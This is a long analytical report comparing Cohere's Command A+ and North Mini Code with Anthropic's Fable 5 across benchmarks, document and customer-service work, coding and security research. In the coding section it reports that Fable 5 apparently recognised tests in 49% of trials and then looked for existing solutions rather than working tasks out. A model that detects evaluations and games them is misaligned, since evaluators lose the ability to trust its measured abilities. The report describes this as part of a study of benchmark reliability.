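Mythos 5 has no independent scores because Anthropic never released it to the public. Fable 5's results are the nearest guide to Mythos 5's capability, but they are a poor guide in cybersecurity, where Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the questions.

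Artificial Analysis had also worked with both developers. It evaluated Fable 5 for Anthropic before the launch, and it tested Cohere's Command A+ and the speed of North Mini Code before their release. A firm that depends on early access has some reason to stay on good terms with developers, but that applies to both companies and could hardly explain a 28-point gap.

A more serious concern is that developers can train their models to do well on public tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that private tests made up 40% of the index's weight, double the share in version 4.1. About 80% of a score in June therefore came from tests that developers could study beforehand. Epoch AI, a research group, sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for tests more aggressively than others. If Cohere did so, the true gap was wider than the index suggests, but there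 is no specific evidence that it did.

### A second index and later scores

Epoch AI also publishes a composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each test's difficulty from many models' results and, rather than using fixed weights, gives more weight to the tests that reveal the most about ability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, set at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 scored 161, the highest of 198 models, and that GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5.5, scored 160. Both indexes put Fable 5 first, but its lead over OpenAI was very small on Epoch's.

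Epoch's index is not much use for assessing Cohere's models. A model needs results on at least four tests to get a score. Epoch's catalogue includes Cohere's older Command A, but Command A+ has no widely reported score.

Other developers soon released models that scored close to Fable 5, but these were not available during the shutdown. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), published on 17 July, gives scores of 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, both within 3 points of Fable 5.

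Artificial Analysis' *Command A+* now gives Command A+ a score of 6, and its *North Mini Code* gives the smaller model a 3. Both scores are from the version 5.0 series, which began in October. Just before that series appeared, Artificial Analysis had Command A+ at 13. The model's score fell by five-sixths between May and November because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, and none of those in version 4.0 remains in its original form. The top score also fell in January, from 73 to 50, when version 4.0 arrived, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

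The new figure is so low partly because Command A+ gets no points from tests that make up nearly half of version 5.0. Opper lists it at 0% on two tests, one in software engineering and one in scientific research, that together account for 30% of the index. Another 15% depends on a test of long office projects, which uses a chess-style rating and counts anything under 500 as zero; Command A+ is rated 356. About 5 of its 6 points come from the test of factual recall and made-up answers. Command A+ plainly cannot do most of the work in version 5.0, but Epoch AI warns that a test is bad at ranking models when their scores are close to 0% or 100%.

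## Document, customer-service and multilingual work

Cohere's case is strongest for office work that requires little knowledge from the model. For example, when a bank employee asks what the lending policy says about self-employed applicants, a search system finds the relevant pages and the model uses them to write an answer. Command A+ did fairly well on tests of some parts of this work, and Cohere also sells the search tools needed for it. But on a test of complete professional assignments, Command A+ rated about a thousand points below Fable 5.

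### How a model answers from a company's documents

Companies usually connect a language model to their files through retrieval-augmented generation: a search system finds relevant passages and the model writes an answer from them. With Cohere's products, a typical system works in four steps:

1. Indexing. Software cuts the documents into passages of a few hundred tokens. Embed 4 turns each passage into a list of numbers, which the software stores in a database.
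2. Retrieval. When someone asks a question, Embed 4 converts it in the same way, and the database returns the closest passages, perhaps 100 of them.
3. Reranking. Rerank 4 compares the question with each of these passages. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the format for Cohere's rerank models: a question and a list of documents go in, and a relevance score for each document comes out. The software keeps the best 20 or so.
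4. Generation. Command A+ receives the question and the remaining passages and writes an answer.

Command A+ can add citations to its final answer. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, says the model tags part of its answer and adds the number of the search result that supports it. In one example, the model gives a day's sales as 10,000 and cites the database result containing that figure. VentureBeat said citations could decide whether a bank, hospital or law firm puts a system into daily use or leaves it as a prototype. Citations make mistakes easier to find, but the model can still misread a passage and cite it, so somebody has to check the answers.

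A customer who replaces Fable 5 has to change only the fourth step. A stronger model cannot make up for a search that misses the right passage. When the search finds it, the model has only a few dozen pages to read, and much of Fable 5's advantage in knowledge and long reasoning goes unused. Customers who let Fable 5 run its own searches and decide what to look for next would lose more by switching, because that is agent work.

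### What fits in the context window

Suppose a bank's policy assistant retrieves 20 passages of 500 tokens for each question, or 10,000 tokens in total. Instructions, the question and the earlier conversation might add another 3,000, so the request would take up about a tenth of Command A+'s 128,000-token window. Fable 5's window of 1 million tokens would be no advantage here.

Suppose the same bank wants to find every contradiction between documents in a 600,000-token file (about 1,500 pages) of loan agreements, amendments and letters. Fable 5 could process the whole file at once. For Command A+, the bank would have to split it into at least five parts, or six to leave room in each for instructions and notes. With six equal parts, only about one in six pairs of passages would fall in the same part. If an agreement defined "default" in one part and an amendment changed the definition in another,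 the model would never process the two together.

The bank could have Command A+ summarise each part and then compare the summaries, but a summary may leave out a clause that matters only because of something in another part. Search works well when the reviewer knows what to look for, but no query covers "every contradiction". The most thorough method would be to cut the file into 12 blocks of 50,000 tokens and run the model on every pair. That takes 66 runs and 6.6 million tokens, eleven times the length of the file, and still misses any problem that appears only when three blocks are read together. Cohere's older models with 256,000-token windows would need three parts instead of five or six, but would have the same difficulty.

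A model that can take in the whole file may still review it poorly. GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, consists of questions about 100 professional documents that average 46 pages. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that the best model passed 33.2% of the time and Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, passed 26.2% of the time. The bank's lawyers would have had to check Fable 5's review as well.

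### Few correct answers from memory, and few inventions

AA-Omniscience measures a model's factual recall without documents or search. Artificial Analysis (2025) built it from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that most other tests reward guessing, which makes models overconfident.

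Artificial Analysis gave Command A+ a non-hallucination score of 86% but an accuracy of only 9%. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, and the non-hallucination score is 100% minus that rate. Command A+ gave wrong answers to 14% of the 91% of questions it did not get right, or about 13% of the whole test, and mostly declined to answer the rest. Its net score of −4 is the 9% it answered correctly minus the 13% it answered wrongly.

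| AA-Omniscience result | Command A+ | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9% | 65% |
| Wrong | about 13% | about 25% |
| Declined or partly answered | about 78% | about 10% |
| Non-hallucination score | 86% | about 29% |
| Net score | −4 | 40 |

Fable 5's net score dates from its launch, while Artificial Analysis lists the 65% among later results. The other Fable 5 figures are calculated from those two, so they are approximate. They are consistent with the firm's comment at launch that Fable 5 led because it knew more, not because it made up fewer answers.

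Command A+'s 86% score comes from how often it declined to answer. When it did answer from memory, it gave about 13 wrong answers for every 9 correct ones, so the 86% is not the chance that an answer is right.

The habit of declining to guess is useful in a policy assistant. Poor recall matters less there because the retrieved passages supply the facts, and "I don't know" is much better than an invented rule when the search fails to find the policy. An accountant who asks about a tax rule without attaching documents would get little from Command A+, while Fable 5 would probably be right about two times in three. AA-Omniscience is only indirect evidence about document work, because a model that declines to guess when it has no documents may still misread the ones it receives.

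### Customer service

Cohere's most impressive published result is in customer service. *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that Command A+ scored 85% on τ²-Bench Telecom, up from 37% for its predecessor, Command A Reasoning.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates calls to a phone company's technical support. The model being tested plays the support agent, with a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing customer accounts. Another language model plays the customer and controls a simulated phone. For example, the agent can switch on roaming itself, but it has to persuade the customer to turn off airplane mode. Software builds each of the 114 tasks in the standard set by combining simple faults, and the agent passes if the phone works at the end. Models did about 20 points worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything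 themselves.

Command A+'s score of 85% would have been remarkable in 2025, when the strongest models that Barres and colleagues tested scored between 34% and 49%, but it was ordinary by May 2026. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists developer-reported scores for 30 models, with an average of 78.6% and a high of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Artificial Analysis placed Fable 5 among the leaders. If its calls were like those in the test, a phone company that replaced Fable 5 with Command A+ might therefore have seen failures go from rare to about one call in seven.

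A harder successor, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is closer to what a bank would need. It simulates a bank whose rules are spread over about 700 linked documents. The agent has to find the right rules during the conversation and then change the customer's account correctly, whereas in the telecom test it receives its policy at the start. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best models succeeded on about 25% of the 97 tasks. They reached only about 40% even with the necessary documents placed in their instructions, so better search alone would not have solved the problem.

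Cohere's announcement doesn't include a banking test result for Command A+. The leading models' low scores suggest that no supplier's unsupervised agent could have replaced a bank's support staff in June. The best score has since risen to 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

### Cohere's own tests, images and languages

Cohere also tested Command A+ inside North on answering questions about files in a company's cloud storage, analyzing data in uploaded spreadsheets, and using information from an earlier conversation. Question answering improved by 20% over Command A Reasoning and spreadsheet analysis by 32%, while the memory score rose from 39% to 54%. A language model graded all three tests.

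Cohere did not make clear whether the first two improvements are relative or in percentage points, so the scores themselves are more informative. Command A+ scored 65% on question answering and 45% on spreadsheets, according to LLM Stats' *Cohere Agentic Question Answering* and *Cohere Data Analysis*. These are modest results on tests that Cohere chose, in its own software. They give a North customer good reason to upgrade from the older model, but Cohere did not run Fable 5 or any other competitor on these tests.

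Command A+ also reads images, which is useful for scanned forms and reports full of charts. It scored 75.1% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, compared with 65.3% for Cohere's earlier vision model. On CharXiv, which tests reasoning about charts, it improved from 46.9% to 52.7%. It still got almost half of those questions wrong, so a company would want to check the model's chart readings before entering them in its accounts. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, it scored 63%, which Artificial Analysis put between Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano, two smaller and cheaper American models.

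Command A+ supports 48 languages, up from 23 in Command A, including several that large developers often neglect, such as Maltese, Irish and Icelandic. Cohere reported gains in translation and in mathematics problems set in Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but again compared the model only with its own older model. Cohere also made the Irish and Maltese parts of the translation test itself. Artificial Analysis runs a separate multilingual test in 16 languages, and Command A+ officially supports all of them except Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese.

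Cohere's list of supported languages shows what it trained the model on, but not whether the model writes better Maltese than Fable 5. A Maltese ministry would have had to try both on its own documents to find out. Cohere's new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, has a more definite benefit. It uses 20% fewer tokens than the previous one for the same Arabic text, so a context window of a given size holds 25% more of it. It uses 18% fewer for Japanese and 16% fewer for Korean.

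### Complete professional assignments

GDPval-AA tests models on 220 tasks that OpenAI developed with experienced professionals in 44 occupations, across fields including finance, law and healthcare. The model gets a web browser and a command line and has to produce a finished document, spreadsheet, slide deck or diagram. Language models then compare two submissions without being told which model made them, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

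Artificial Analysis replaced the first version of GDPval-AA on 16 June. Version 2 set human performance at 1000, let models work for up to 250 turns instead of 100, and introduced a rotating panel of judges. Ratings from the two versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, as of 3 June, supplies the version 1 ratings for every model below except Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. A dash means the firm's announcement of version 2 gave no rating.

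| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, with fallback | 1932 | 1818 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 1638 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 1531 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | 1481 | – |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1171 | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 1168 | – |
| Command A+ (open weights) | 919 | – |

The Elo formula converts a difference in ratings into an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

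Fable 5 was 1,013 points ahead of Command A+ in version 1, which the formula converts to an expected win rate of 99.7%. Command A+ would produce the better work in about one task out of 340. Command A+ would win about 19% of the time against Mistral Medium 3.5, its closest rival among suppliers outside the United States and China.

The 99.7% is an extrapolation. Artificial Analysis now mostly compares models with similar ratings, so judges may seldom or never have compared work by these two directly. A win also means only that one submission was better. A model could lose every comparison and still write competent memos that satisfy the customer. But a gap this large probably includes many tasks on which Command A+ produced work a professional could not use.

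Part of the explanation is that these tasks require a model to understand documents, plan, write code to build the files, and correct its own mistakes over many turns. Command A+'s smaller context window may also hurt its performance. Under the current rules, a model has to summarise its progress and discard the earlier turns when its window is 70% full, and Command A+ reaches that point much sooner than Fable 5.

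The gap was narrower on finance questions. In AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance*, Fable 5 had an accuracy of 90.34% and Command A+ 79.41%, so Command A+ made about twice as many mistakes. An analyst who checks every answer might accept that error rate, depending on how long the checking takes.

Some users had good reason to want the stronger model anyway. Hebbia, which sells AI for financial research, tests each new Claude model on answering questions and finding citations in financial documents. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Fable 5 passed Hebbia's tests by the widest margin its researcher had measured. That is a customer story on the developer's own website, but independent results also favor Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that it came first on all eight of Artificial Analysis's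 indices for particular kinds of work, including finance, law and healthcare.

A company that wants a downloadable model to produce finished office work has a much better choice now than in June. On the latest version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 10 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

### What Cohere's customers measured

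The most detailed results come from CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI. Cohere (2026) describes how CoreWeave added North to its customer support in 90 days. When a customer reports a problem in Slack, a support engineer starts a North agent, which fills in details such as the customer's region and computing cluster. The engineer checks these details and confirms the ticket. A second agent searches CoreWeave's documentation and records of past problems, then suggests a solution. North runs in CoreWeave's own data centres, so customer data stays there.

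Average resolution time fell from four to eight days to two to five days. Cohere credits both North and better internal procedures, and their effects can't be separated without a comparison group. Customer satisfaction was between 4.9 and 5.0 for most tickets, but Cohere says these scores continued, which suggests they were already high. Cohere also mentions more accurate routing but gives no figure. CoreWeave's experience is reasonable evidence that Cohere's software can help a support team whose engineers stay in charge. However, this was three months before Command A+, and CoreWeave did not test North against a Claude model.

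Draftwise, which makes contract software for lawyers, built its system from Cohere's Command, Embed and Rerank models. Cohere's *Customer Stories* credits Cohere with a 30% improvement in the quality of Draftwise's search results. The improvement was in finding the right passages, the part of the job that Fable 5's withdrawal did not affect.

The figures from Ensemble, which handles billing for American hospitals, are larger but harder to attribute to North. HIT Consultant reports that the company submitted appeals against refused insurance claims 40% faster, won 15% more of them, and resolved patients' calls in 35% less time. These gains came from Ensemble's wider collection of AI tools, including call assistants and software that predicts refusals, not from North alone. In March, Ensemble (2026) announced that it would build a custom billing model with Cohere, but it had no results to report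 yet.

Other well-known customers have endorsed Cohere's products without providing measurements. Royal Bank of Canada runs a banking version of North on its own premises, according to BetaKit's *Cohere pitches security and productivity with general release of North*. A large bank's willingness to deploy North is some evidence in its favor, because banking is heavily regulated, but it doesn't show how well North answers questions. An engineer at the software company Notion praised Rerank on a promotional AWS page, and Fujitsu's technology chief praised Command A+ in Cohere's launch announcement. Fujitsu also sells a Japanese model built with Cohere.

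BetaKit reported that nine weeks after signing its partnership with Cohere in July 2025, Bell was rolling North out to its managers and had identified more than 100 uses for it, though this doesn't show how much the product helped. Bell uses Google's Gemini models for chats with its own customers. Google Cloud's *Bell Canada* reports that AI resolved over half of more than 16 million such chats and that 81% of customers found getting help effortless. Bell may have chosen Google before Cohere had a suitable product, but Cohere has not published customer-service results on a similar scale.

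## Software engineering

North Mini Code, a small programming model Cohere released the same day as Fable 5, could replace Fable 5 on minor coding jobs if a programmer checked the results. It solved about two-thirds of the problems on a standard bug-fixing test, while Fable 5 solved 95%. Command A+ was weaker than North Mini Code at agentic coding, despite being seven times its size. Neither model could plausibly replace Fable 5 for changing a large codebase for hours without supervision, the use Anthropic promoted most heavily.

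### How the coding tests work

The two SWE-bench benchmarks use real problems from software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature. It must find the relevant files and submit a patch. The project's tests then check that the patch works and has not broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and correct tests, according to SWE-bench. SWE-bench Pro is harder and requires larger changes across several files.

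In Terminal-Bench, a model works at a computer's command line, where it has to run commands, read the output and change its plan when something fails. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives the example of training a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier's file has to be smaller than 150 megabytes, and its accuracy on unseen reviews has to be at least 62%. The model gets credit for a task only if it passes every check.

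SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both have known faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models that had seen the problems during training were more likely to solve them, so a high score partly reflects exposure to the test. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit found that 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. Some could be passed only by guessing the exact class names the original programmers had chosen.

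### Which scores are comparable

A coding score depends on both the model and its harness. The Center for AI Safety tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-bench Pro, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a score of 38.3% with Terminus 2, a plain command-line harness, and 50.7% with OpenAI's own Codex. The full-size GPT-5.4 gained only about 4 points from the same change. Small models may therefore depend more on the harness, which matters for a model as small as North Mini Code.

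Terminal-Bench scores also depend on the version. Version 2.1, which Terminal-Bench (2026) announced in May, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some had instructions that did not match their tests, and others relied on outside software that had since changed. Most models scored higher after the fixes, by up to 12.1%. Anthropic reported Fable 5's results on version 2.1, while Cohere reported North Mini Code's on version 2.0 and on Terminal-Bench Hard, a separate test that Artificial Analysis runs.

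North Mini Code's main results are 67.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 40.2% on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs with one attempt per problem in each, according to Cohere's model card. Cohere also reports 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified for an earlier version of the model, but that score counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passes. The earlier version scored 55.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with ten attempts, while the released model scored 36.0% with one. Ten attempts are useful to a customer whose own tests can identify a good patch, but many real bugs come without such tests.

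Cohere reports that Command A+ scored 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, and names the harness but not the number of attempts. Artificial Analysis also measured about 25%, so Cohere's figure is probably not the best of several attempts.

The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro as 80.3%, and the same set of results lists 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but both scores are Mythos 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 80% on SWE-bench Pro and 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for Fable 5. The difference is larger on Terminal-Bench because Fable 5's safety classifiers sent 20.9% of its attempts to Opus 4.8.

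The table shows scores for one attempt per task, though this is an assumption for Command A+'s 25%. A dash means there is no score for that combination of test and harness.

| Test and harness | Claude Fable 5 | North Mini Code | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent | 95.0% | 61.0% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | – | 67.6% | – |
| SWE-bench Pro, each developer's own setup | 80% | 40.2% | – |
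| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus 2 | 80.5% | – | 17.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, mini-SWE-agent | 84.3% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Cohere's own setup | – | 36.0% | – |
| Terminal-Bench Hard, Terminus 2 | – | 31.1% | 25% |

The fairest way to compare North Mini Code with Fable 5 is to run both with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that SWE-bench's maintainers use to compare models on equal terms. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 95.0% of the problems with this harness, and Cohere reports 61.0% for North Mini Code, which therefore failed nearly eight times as often. Cohere's figure comes from its description of a stage before the end of training, so the released model may do slightly better.

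The fairest comparison for Command A+ is Vals AI's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which Command A+ and Fable 5 both used Terminus 2. Fable 5 completed about 72 of the 89 tasks and Command A+ about 16 (18%). Command A+ also used more than three times as many tokens per task. It ranks 75th of the 76 entries on Vals AI's final list, which includes models released as late as September. Mistral Medium 3.5, which was only 2 points ahead of Command A+ on overall ability, scored 39% on this benchmark. A customer who wanted a supplier outside the United States and China therefore had good reason to prefer Mistral to Command A+ for this kind of work.

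North Mini Code's 36.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is not directly comparable to Fable 5's results on version 2.1. Even if the repairs in version 2.1 had raised North Mini Code's score by 12 points, about the largest gain any model made, it would have reached only 48%.

Faults in SWE-bench Pro could not account for all of Fable 5's lead over North Mini Code there, even if OpenAI is right that 30% of the tasks are broken. In the worst case for Fable 5, it passed every broken task and North Mini Code passed none. Out of every 100 tasks, Fable 5 would then have solved 50 of the 70 sound ones and North Mini Code 40. Fable 5's real lead on the sound tasks was almost certainly wider.

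Fable 5's scores may also slightly overstate its ability, because it seems to recognise some tests. Snorkel AI (2026) tested it on a different set of software tasks and found signs that it recognised the test in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 2% for GPT-5.5. Models that recognised the test tended to look for an existing solution rather than work one out. Cohere removed the repositories used in both SWE-bench tests from North Mini Code's practice tasks. All this falls far short of explaining the 34-point gap, but Fable 5 might do less well on a customer's own code than on the tests, because that code has no published solution to find.

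### How Cohere trained North Mini Code

Cohere trained the model for agent work in three stages after its basic training on text and code. In the first two, the model learned from examples. The first stage used a broad mixture that was 70% code, mostly examples of an agent using tools. The second used a smaller set of 4.5 billion tokens, limited to agent work and reasoning, in which Cohere had checked that the tool commands and results were correct. The maximum length of an example rose from 64,000 tokens in the first stage to 128,000 in the second.

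The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Software sets up a copy of a coding project or a computer terminal and gives the model a task.
2. The model makes eight separate attempts, running commands and editing files as it would for a customer.
3. Automatic tests check each attempt. A success earns a reward of 1, and a failure or an invalid tool command earns 0.
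4. Training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

Cohere left out tasks that the model solved in all eight attempts or in none, since identical results give the model nothing to learn from. Across the training stages, Cohere used more than 70,000 tasks from about 5,000 code repositories.

Reinforcement learning raised North Mini Code's single-attempt score by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by 3.0 points on SWE-bench. After this training, the model also took fewer steps, issued fewer faulty commands and was less likely to repeat the same command in a loop. Human evaluators preferred the final model to the version before reinforcement learning 66.1% of the time, though on only 85 samples. These results show that the training worked, but they compare the model only with its earlier version.

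Cohere also trained the model in several harnesses, because a model trained on only one set of tools may perform poorly when a customer's software offers another. SWE-agent, for example, has special commands for editing files, while mini-SWE-agent has a single command line. Adding data from other harnesses, which made up 6% of the second-stage mixture, improved results in the open-source harness OpenCode by 10% without hurting those in SWE-agent. That should make it easier for a displaced customer to use the model in an existing coding tool.

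### Compared with models of its own size

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, compared North Mini Code with Qwen3.6 35B A3B, the Alibaba model with the same number of active parameters. He used the results in Cohere's release:

| Test | North Mini Code | Qwen3.6 35B A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 36.0 | 51.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 31.1 | 35.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.6 | 73.4 |
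| SWE-bench Pro | 40.2 | 49.5 |
| SciCode | 38.2 | 35.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 70.3 | 80.4 |

The first four are agent tests. SciCode and LiveCodeBench are closer to ordinary code writing, in which the model gets a problem and returns a program. Raschka thinks the six shouldn't be treated as one measure of coding, because a model can be good at writing a self-contained program and still lose track of a task that takes dozens of tool commands. Google's Gemma 4 beat North Mini Code on both code-writing tests but did much worse on SWE-bench, perhaps because Cohere trained its model specifically for agent work.

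Qwen beat North Mini Code on all four agent tests, even though North Mini Code was built for agents. Artificial Analysis had put North Mini Code only about 2 points behind Qwen on coding, but based that measure on two tests, Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode. Terminal-Bench Hard is the agent test where North Mini Code comes closest to Qwen, and SciCode is the only one of the six tests where it beats Qwen. It is 9 points behind on SWE-bench Pro and more than 15 behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Raschka warns that the numbers come from several sources with different harnesses, time limits and hardware, so the exact differences are uncertain, but Qwen's lead on all four agent tests is harder to dismiss.

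North Mini Code also produced more output tokens than most comparable models when Artificial Analysis ran it on the whole Intelligence Index. Cohere's API partly makes up for this by generating about 199 tokens per second, faster than several rivals. On a customer's own hardware, the extra tokens take up time and capacity that other programmers could use.

The model is also narrow. It scored 37% on the simulated phone-support calls, compared with 85% for Command A+. But Command A+ did worse than this model on Terminal-Bench Hard and about the same on SciCode. A company that wanted Cohere to replace Fable 5 for both its programmers and its support staff would have needed to run both models.

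### Long tasks

Anthropic marketed Fable 5 largely for long tasks, and its main example came from the payments company Stripe. According to Anthropic, Stripe reported that in early testing Fable 5 completed a migration across a codebase with 50 million lines of Ruby in one day. A migration replaces something, such as an old library, throughout a program. Stripe estimated that the migration would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

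This is a customer's account that Anthropic chose to publish, and no outside tester checked it. The two months are an estimate, because nobody did the work by hand. Anthropic does not say how many mistakes Stripe's engineers had to correct. Migrations suit agents because they usually involve similar changes in thousands of places, and the existing tests can reveal many errors. The result is weaker evidence of how well the model would design a new system.

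Even so, a replacement would have to work on a codebase too large for any model to take in at once. At roughly ten tokens per line, 50 million lines is about 500 million tokens, or 500 times Fable 5's context window. An agent has to search the code, change one part, run the tests, keep notes and move on, perhaps thousands of times.

Small error rates compound over that many steps. In the earlier invented example, a model that got each step right 99% of the time finished about 61% of its 50-step tasks. At 95% per step, it would finish about 8% (0.95^50).

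The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one, but neither is quite true. A model that misunderstands a codebase will repeat the same mistake, and a good agent runs the tests and fixes much of what it breaks. If the 95% model corrected four out of every five of its errors, it would do as well as the 99% model does without any repair. Cohere's work on faulty commands and loops therefore addressed the right problem. But every attempt in its reinforcement learning had to fit within 128,000 tokens, so North Mini Code had no practice at jobs that need many more tokens.

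Harder tests support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's lead grows with the length and difficulty of the task. FrontierCode, from the AI coding company Cognition, has 150 tasks, graded partly on whether a patch meets the project's standards. On the hardest tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Opus 4.8 13.4% and GPT-5.5 5.7%. Fable 5 also came first, ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in FrontierSWE, where agents get 20 hours for each of 17 problems, such as speeding up a compiler. But it was less than 2 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own run of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

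Results from after the shutdown show that models can be much further apart on a harder test than on an easier one. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, scored 68% on Vals AI's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, not very far behind Fable 5's 80.5%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, GLM 5.2 scored 5.1% and Fable 5 scored 33.8%, both in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. The harness may have favoured Fable 5, but the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, where Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, suggests that the effect is modest. Since GLM 5.2 did so much worse on the harder test, Command A+, which scored only 17.6% on the easier one, would probably have completed almost nothing on it.

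### Which coding jobs could move

Small fixes were the best candidates to move to North Mini Code, because SWE-bench Verified consists of similar problems and a programmer can review a short patch quickly. Suppose a team has 100 small bugs, each of which takes an hour to fix by hand, and checking a model's patch takes ten minutes. If each model succeeds as often as it did on the test and reviewers catch every bad patch, the team needs about 22 hours with Fable 5 and between 49 and 56 hours with North Mini Code, compared with 100 hours without a model. Many teams would accept saving about half of the work with North Mini Code, although Fable 5 saves nearly four-fifths.

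Writing tests could also move to Cohere's models, because a programmer can check a new test right away by running it, then breaking the code on purpose to see whether the test fails. Code completion, in which the model writes the next few lines or a short function, could probably move too. North Mini Code's 70.3% on LiveCodeBench suggests that it can write short programs well enough, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds. However, Cohere trained the model for agent work, and it tends to produce many tokens, which could make suggestions slow to appear.

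Fable 5 ran only on outside servers, and Anthropic kept all traffic for 30 days, so a bank with strict rules could not have used it on its most sensitive code. North Mini Code could do some of the work on such code on the bank's own machines. That was valuable, but Fable 5's withdrawal had not interrupted this work.

Customers who could send their code to an outside provider had little reason to choose North Mini Code for its quality, because Opus 4.8 was still available and scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Cohere's model made the most sense for teams that had to run a model locally or wanted protection against another US government order.

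Neither Cohere model could take over unattended changes across a large codebase. When a model fails on more than a third of small bugs, someone has to check every change, and checking thousands of connected changes can take as long as making them. A team could divide a migration into small pieces and give them to North Mini Code one at a time, with engineers planning the order and reviewing each result. That might still be faster than doing everything by hand, but the engineers would be doing work that Stripe had given to Fable 5.

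## Security research and science

Security specialists and biologists using Fable 5 were already getting many of their answers from Opus 4.8, so the shutdown most affected the organisations with Mythos 5. None of the main public tests of security ability from that summer included a Cohere model, so there is no direct evidence of how much of those organisations' work Cohere could have taken over. Command A+ was far behind on expert-level science questions, although it outscored Fable 5 on one well-known test if Fable 5's refusals count as wrong answers.

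### Who used Mythos 5, and for what

Fable 5 was never suitable for the most sensitive security work. In Anthropic's tests, with the fallback switched off, the classifiers stopped it from making any progress on tasks that involved attacking software. Organisations that needed a model for such tasks, to test their own defences, had to join Project Glasswing.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each new organisation first had to meet security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some of the roughly 200 had therefore probably not started using the model when the order came on 12 June. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's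 *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). From 9 June, everyone who had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5.

The partners mainly searched their own software for flaws and repaired them. In the first weeks they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Partners also used the model to check new code before release and to simulate attacks on their own systems. At one bank, it helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

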